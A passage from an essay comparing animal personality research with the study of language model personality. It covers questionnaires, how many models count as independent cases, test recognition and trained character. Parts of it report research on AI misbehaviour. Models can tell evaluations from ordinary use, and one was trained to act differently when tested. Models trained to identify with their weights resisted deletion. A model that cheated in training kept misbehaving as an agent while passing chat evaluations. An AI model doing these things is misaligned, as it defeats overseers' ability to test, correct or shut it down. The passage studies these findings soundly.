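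Published figures also depend on what counts as the individual. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) treated each persona as an individual and measured seven features of its language in repeated samples. The average intraclass correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.51, depending on which model played the personas. Models also differ in how consistent they are without an assigned persona, and a single repeatability figure for "language models" would hide that difference. In the ADHD study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the self-ratings of DeepSeek V3.2 without a persona had a standard deviation of 6.28 points between runs, compared with 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

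Philosophers have also asked where a language model's mind would be if it had one. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates. The hardware is a poor candidate because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may process several conversations at once. The model in general is also doubtful, because it behaves so differently in different contexts that no one character describes it. Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest candidates are the model as it runs in one conversation and two that involve the persona. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the thread of a conversation, which can continue even if the company switches models halfway through.

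If Chalmers is right, many individuals exist only for a short conversation, so researchers could not retest them months later unless someone resumed the conversation. A researcher can also save a conversation and continue it twice from the same point. Animal research does not help decide whether the two continuations are one individual or two.

Asking a model what "I" refers to does not settle the question, because its answer depends on its training. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Before this training, fewer than 1 per cent of the models' responses identified an identical copy as the model itself. The figure rose to 70 per cent for versions trained to identify with their weights, but was 0 per cent for those trained to identify with one running process. A questionnaire item such as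 "I tend to give way" is therefore ambiguous, since "I" could mean this conversation or every copy of the model.

### How many independent cases there are

Contreras warns that the 25 models in the study of self-reports and behaviour are "not independent draws", because models of different sizes from the same developer share training data and methods. Suppose a developer trains its four models to write long answers and to describe themselves as thorough. All four will count as evidence of a correlation between self-report and behaviour, although they reflect a single training decision.

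Language models are not fully independent of one another. Researchers who compare human societies call this Galton's problem. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains it for languages, which may share a feature because they have a common ancestor or because their speakers were in contact. Animals are not fully independent either, since zoo chimpanzees may be siblings and octopuses from one brood develop in similar ways. But geneticists can often work out how animals are related, whereas a developer may not disclose what went into a model.

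If *n* cases have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their average contains as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent cases. With a ρ of 0.3, 25 models would contain as much information as about three independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to the errors of nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine models provided only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would be expected to happen less than once if their errors were independent. By the same measure, human judges provided 5.8 independent votes.

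Larger and more varied panels help little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found only about two effective votes in a panel of 32. In *SynthAVE* (2026), errors correlated at 0.53 between models from the same family and at 0.34 between models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

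However, these studies counted mistakes on tasks, and two models that misread the same sentence may still differ in how often they refuse requests. Nobody knows how many independent cases a sample of 25 models contains. If all 25 were independent, the correlation of 0.40 that Contreras found for verbosity would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.69. If they were equivalent to only ten independent cases, the interval would be from −0.31 to 0.82. Contreras checked that leaving out any one developer did not change the conclusions, which guards against one family dominating the result but not against influences that all developers share.

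Running the same models more often does not solve this problem. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) explains that repeating a prompt only samples the same distribution again, so the results generalise safely only to that model and similar conditions. Contreras therefore weighted the repeated runs so that each model counted once in the factor analysis.

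Biologists who compare species use family trees to allow for shared ancestry, and researchers can estimate similar trees for models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes PhyloLM, a method that treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as a variant of that gene, then calculates the genetic distance between models. But a tree would be incomplete if a developer had trained its model on text from another company's model, much as a family tree of languages leaves out borrowed words.

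### Resemblance without common descent

De Waal's argument from common ancestry does not apply to language models, which produce human-like language because developers trained them on human writing. A model could write "I'm nervous about this" whether or not anything inside it works like nervousness. Resemblance to humans is therefore much weaker evidence of a shared process in a model than in an ape.

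When a language model writes like a nervous person, the text alone is not evidence for or against an internal state like nervousness. To continue a story about a nervous person convincingly, a model may need a state that affects its choices much as nervousness affects a person's. Researchers would have to find that state and show what it does. An octopus can be easier to interpret, even though it is only distantly related to us, because we know it did not learn to switch from pulling a clam open to drilling into its shell by reading about people.

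Training on human text can also make projection harder to detect. The method that Weiss and colleagues used could sometimes detect an implicit personality theory, such as the belief that curious apes are playful, because only the raters held it. But a language model can learn the same theory from novels, school reports and psychology articles. If it plays a curious character, it may also describe that character as playful. The theory would then appear as a difference between subjects, which the method treats as genuine, even if no human raters were involved.

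A theory about which traits go together may become true of a model's behaviour because the model has learned it. If a model has learned from stories that curious characters are playful, it may really become more playful whenever it acts curious, and an observer who reports this is not projecting. The observer could still be wrong to expect the link to hold in situations that stories rarely describe, such as managing files on a computer.

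Researchers could test this by training copies of a model on stories in which curious characters are always solemn. If the copies changed their questionnaire answers but stayed just as playful in unrelated tasks, the original link between curiosity and playfulness in their answers probably came from the theory. Language models would be poor judges of the result because they may have learned the same theory from similar text.

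### A subject that can recognise the test

Clever Hans watched his questioners closely, but he could not read about the tests beforehand. During training, a language model may have seen the questionnaire, its scoring key and articles about how other models answered it. Contreras cites researchers who reword items so that models cannot rely on memory, and a study in which models' answers became more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they saw more items. Job applicants may also give socially desirable answers, so in this respect a model is more like them than like an ape.

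Models can also often distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify records of both. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At each of the three companies whose closed models were tested, the newest model did better than the older ones.

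Some of this success may come from recognising the type of task. About 44 per cent of the ordinary-use records showed a model working as an agent, mostly on coding, compared with 24 per cent of the evaluations. The study measured whether models can recognise an evaluation when asked, which is different from whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. But other researchers have trained a model to change its behaviour when it recognises a test, so the problem is possible in principle. In Kaplan's own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests were as good at revealing changes in the models as the other questions were. A researcher relying on a personality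 test should still compare its scores with records of the model's ordinary use, as other researchers have compared crickets' behaviour in the laboratory and in the wild.

### Training compared with selective breeding

Developers also train models towards a chosen character. Beckmann and Butlin describe how Anthropic bases the training of its Claude models on a document that sets out a character and values. Anyone who measures Claude's personality is therefore partly measuring how well that training worked.

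Dog breeding is partly comparable to training a language model. People have bred Labradors to be friendly, and still regard their friendliness as real. A trait that developers chose for a model can likewise be a lasting difference that predicts its behaviour. But breeders select dogs by behaviour or appearance, because dogs do not describe themselves. Developers can train a model's self-descriptions directly, and these may change more than its behaviour does.

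Changing what a model identifies with can also change its choices. The training dialogues that Hao and Ho used contained no preferences or intentions, yet models trained to identify with their weights became much more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights. The models made these choices in written scenarios, so the results do not establish how they would act if they controlled a real computer.

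Training on something that resembles the test can also improve the score without improving the behaviour. Kaplan describes a model that learned to cheat during training and then behaved badly in other ways. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat evaluations, but it continued to misbehave when working as an agent. A breeder who selected dogs only for staying calm around a plastic hand might produce dogs that pass the shelter test but still guard food from people.

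### What is easier to study in a model

A model without stored memories responds to the same object as if for the first time in every new conversation, so researchers can reuse it, whereas the baboon researchers needed a different food each year. Researchers also cannot return Mona to the moment before she saw the crate, but they can save a conversation just before a model does something interesting, change one word and see whether the model still does it.

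Researchers can also change a language model by a known amount. Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. Kaplan then made several versions of two small open models by training them on different mixtures of good and subtly harmful medical advice. At one extreme all the advice was good, and at the other all of it was harmful. This tested whether the measurements could detect a known change, a check that is rarely possible in animal personality research.

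Kaplan's experiment also shows that behavioural tests can miss changes that readings of a model's internal state reveal. One of the two models reasons in writing before it answers. As the share of harmful advice grew, its internal readings shifted steadily, but its answers hardly changed until the share reached 90 per cent. When Kaplan switched off the written reasoning, the answers shifted steadily too.

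*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) describes a more direct test of what a trait does. The researchers compared responses high and low in a trait to find the model's internal representation of it, then altered that representation and measured how the model's behaviour changed in broader social tasks. Keepers who rate apes can't run a comparable test, because they can't raise or lower an ape's fearfulness at will. But outsiders usually can't inspect the internal states of closed models, and a researcher who chooses the examples of "high" and "low" boldness still has to show that the resulting representation is one of boldness.

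### Whether to call it personality

*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) rejects the comparison most strongly. It lists six defining features of personality traits and concludes that language models' responses to personality tests do not fully meet any of them.

| Feature of a trait | Their assessment of language models |
|---|---|
| Internal to the individual | Mixed evidence, and many researchers doubt it |
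| Stable over time | Too little evidence |
| Consistent across situations | Scores change with the prompt and the conversation partner |
| Different between individuals | Most models give similar, socially desirable answers |
| Related to behaviour | Mixed evidence |
| A useful summary of behaviour | Human traits describe models poorly |

This is a good case against giving models a human questionnaire and calling the result their personality, but a weaker one against models having any traits, since most of the evidence comes from Big Five tests. Contreras reports that models refused to answer fewer than 0.1 per cent of the items written for them, and cites research in which they refused nearly 30 per cent of items on standard human scales. Whether models are consistent also depends on what counts as the individual. If a new system prompt creates a new individual, different scores under different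 prompts are no more inconsistent than different scores from two individuals such as Mona and Otto.

Zierahn and colleagues accept that models may have stable characteristics of their own, such as how strictly they follow instructions. They want researchers to look for these characteristics without assuming they match human traits. Many animal researchers would agree, since they found that human personality dimensions only partly fit other species.

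*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes studying models as "psychometric subjects" without assuming that they are psychological subjects in the human sense. It warns against both dismissing psychological organisation because a system is artificial and inferring a human-like inner life from fluent behaviour. De Waal and the critics of anthropomorphism accused each other of similar errors about animals. The proposed profile of a model would include whether its confidence matches its accuracy and how easily users can influence it, and would apply only to a particular version and area of use.

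The proposal draws on the biologist Michael Levin's view that cognition forms a continuum, from cells and tissues to animals and machines. This may be a useful reason to study very different systems with similar methods. But apes and models have no common ancestor, so the continuum gives no reason to expect the same traits in both. Each item in the profile would also need its own evidence of validity, because a model can learn to write "I may be wrong" without getting better at judging when it is wrong.

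Behavioural ecologists could take the simpler position that personality only means repeatable differences in behaviour. It would then not matter whether models descend from us, feel anything or learned their behaviour from novels. This definition is enough for someone who wants to predict which of two models will warn users more often. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as an individual, because they cannot calculate repeatability until they have grouped the scores by individual.

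One way to decide is to choose the grouping that predicts behaviour best. Beckmann and Butlin describe a similar approach by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who look for the entities whose behaviour we can predict by attributing simple, coherent beliefs and desires to them. In the invented example, the role (pharmacist or travel guide) predicts the number of warnings far better than the model (A or B) does. If the system prompts barely affected warnings, the model might be the better grouping.
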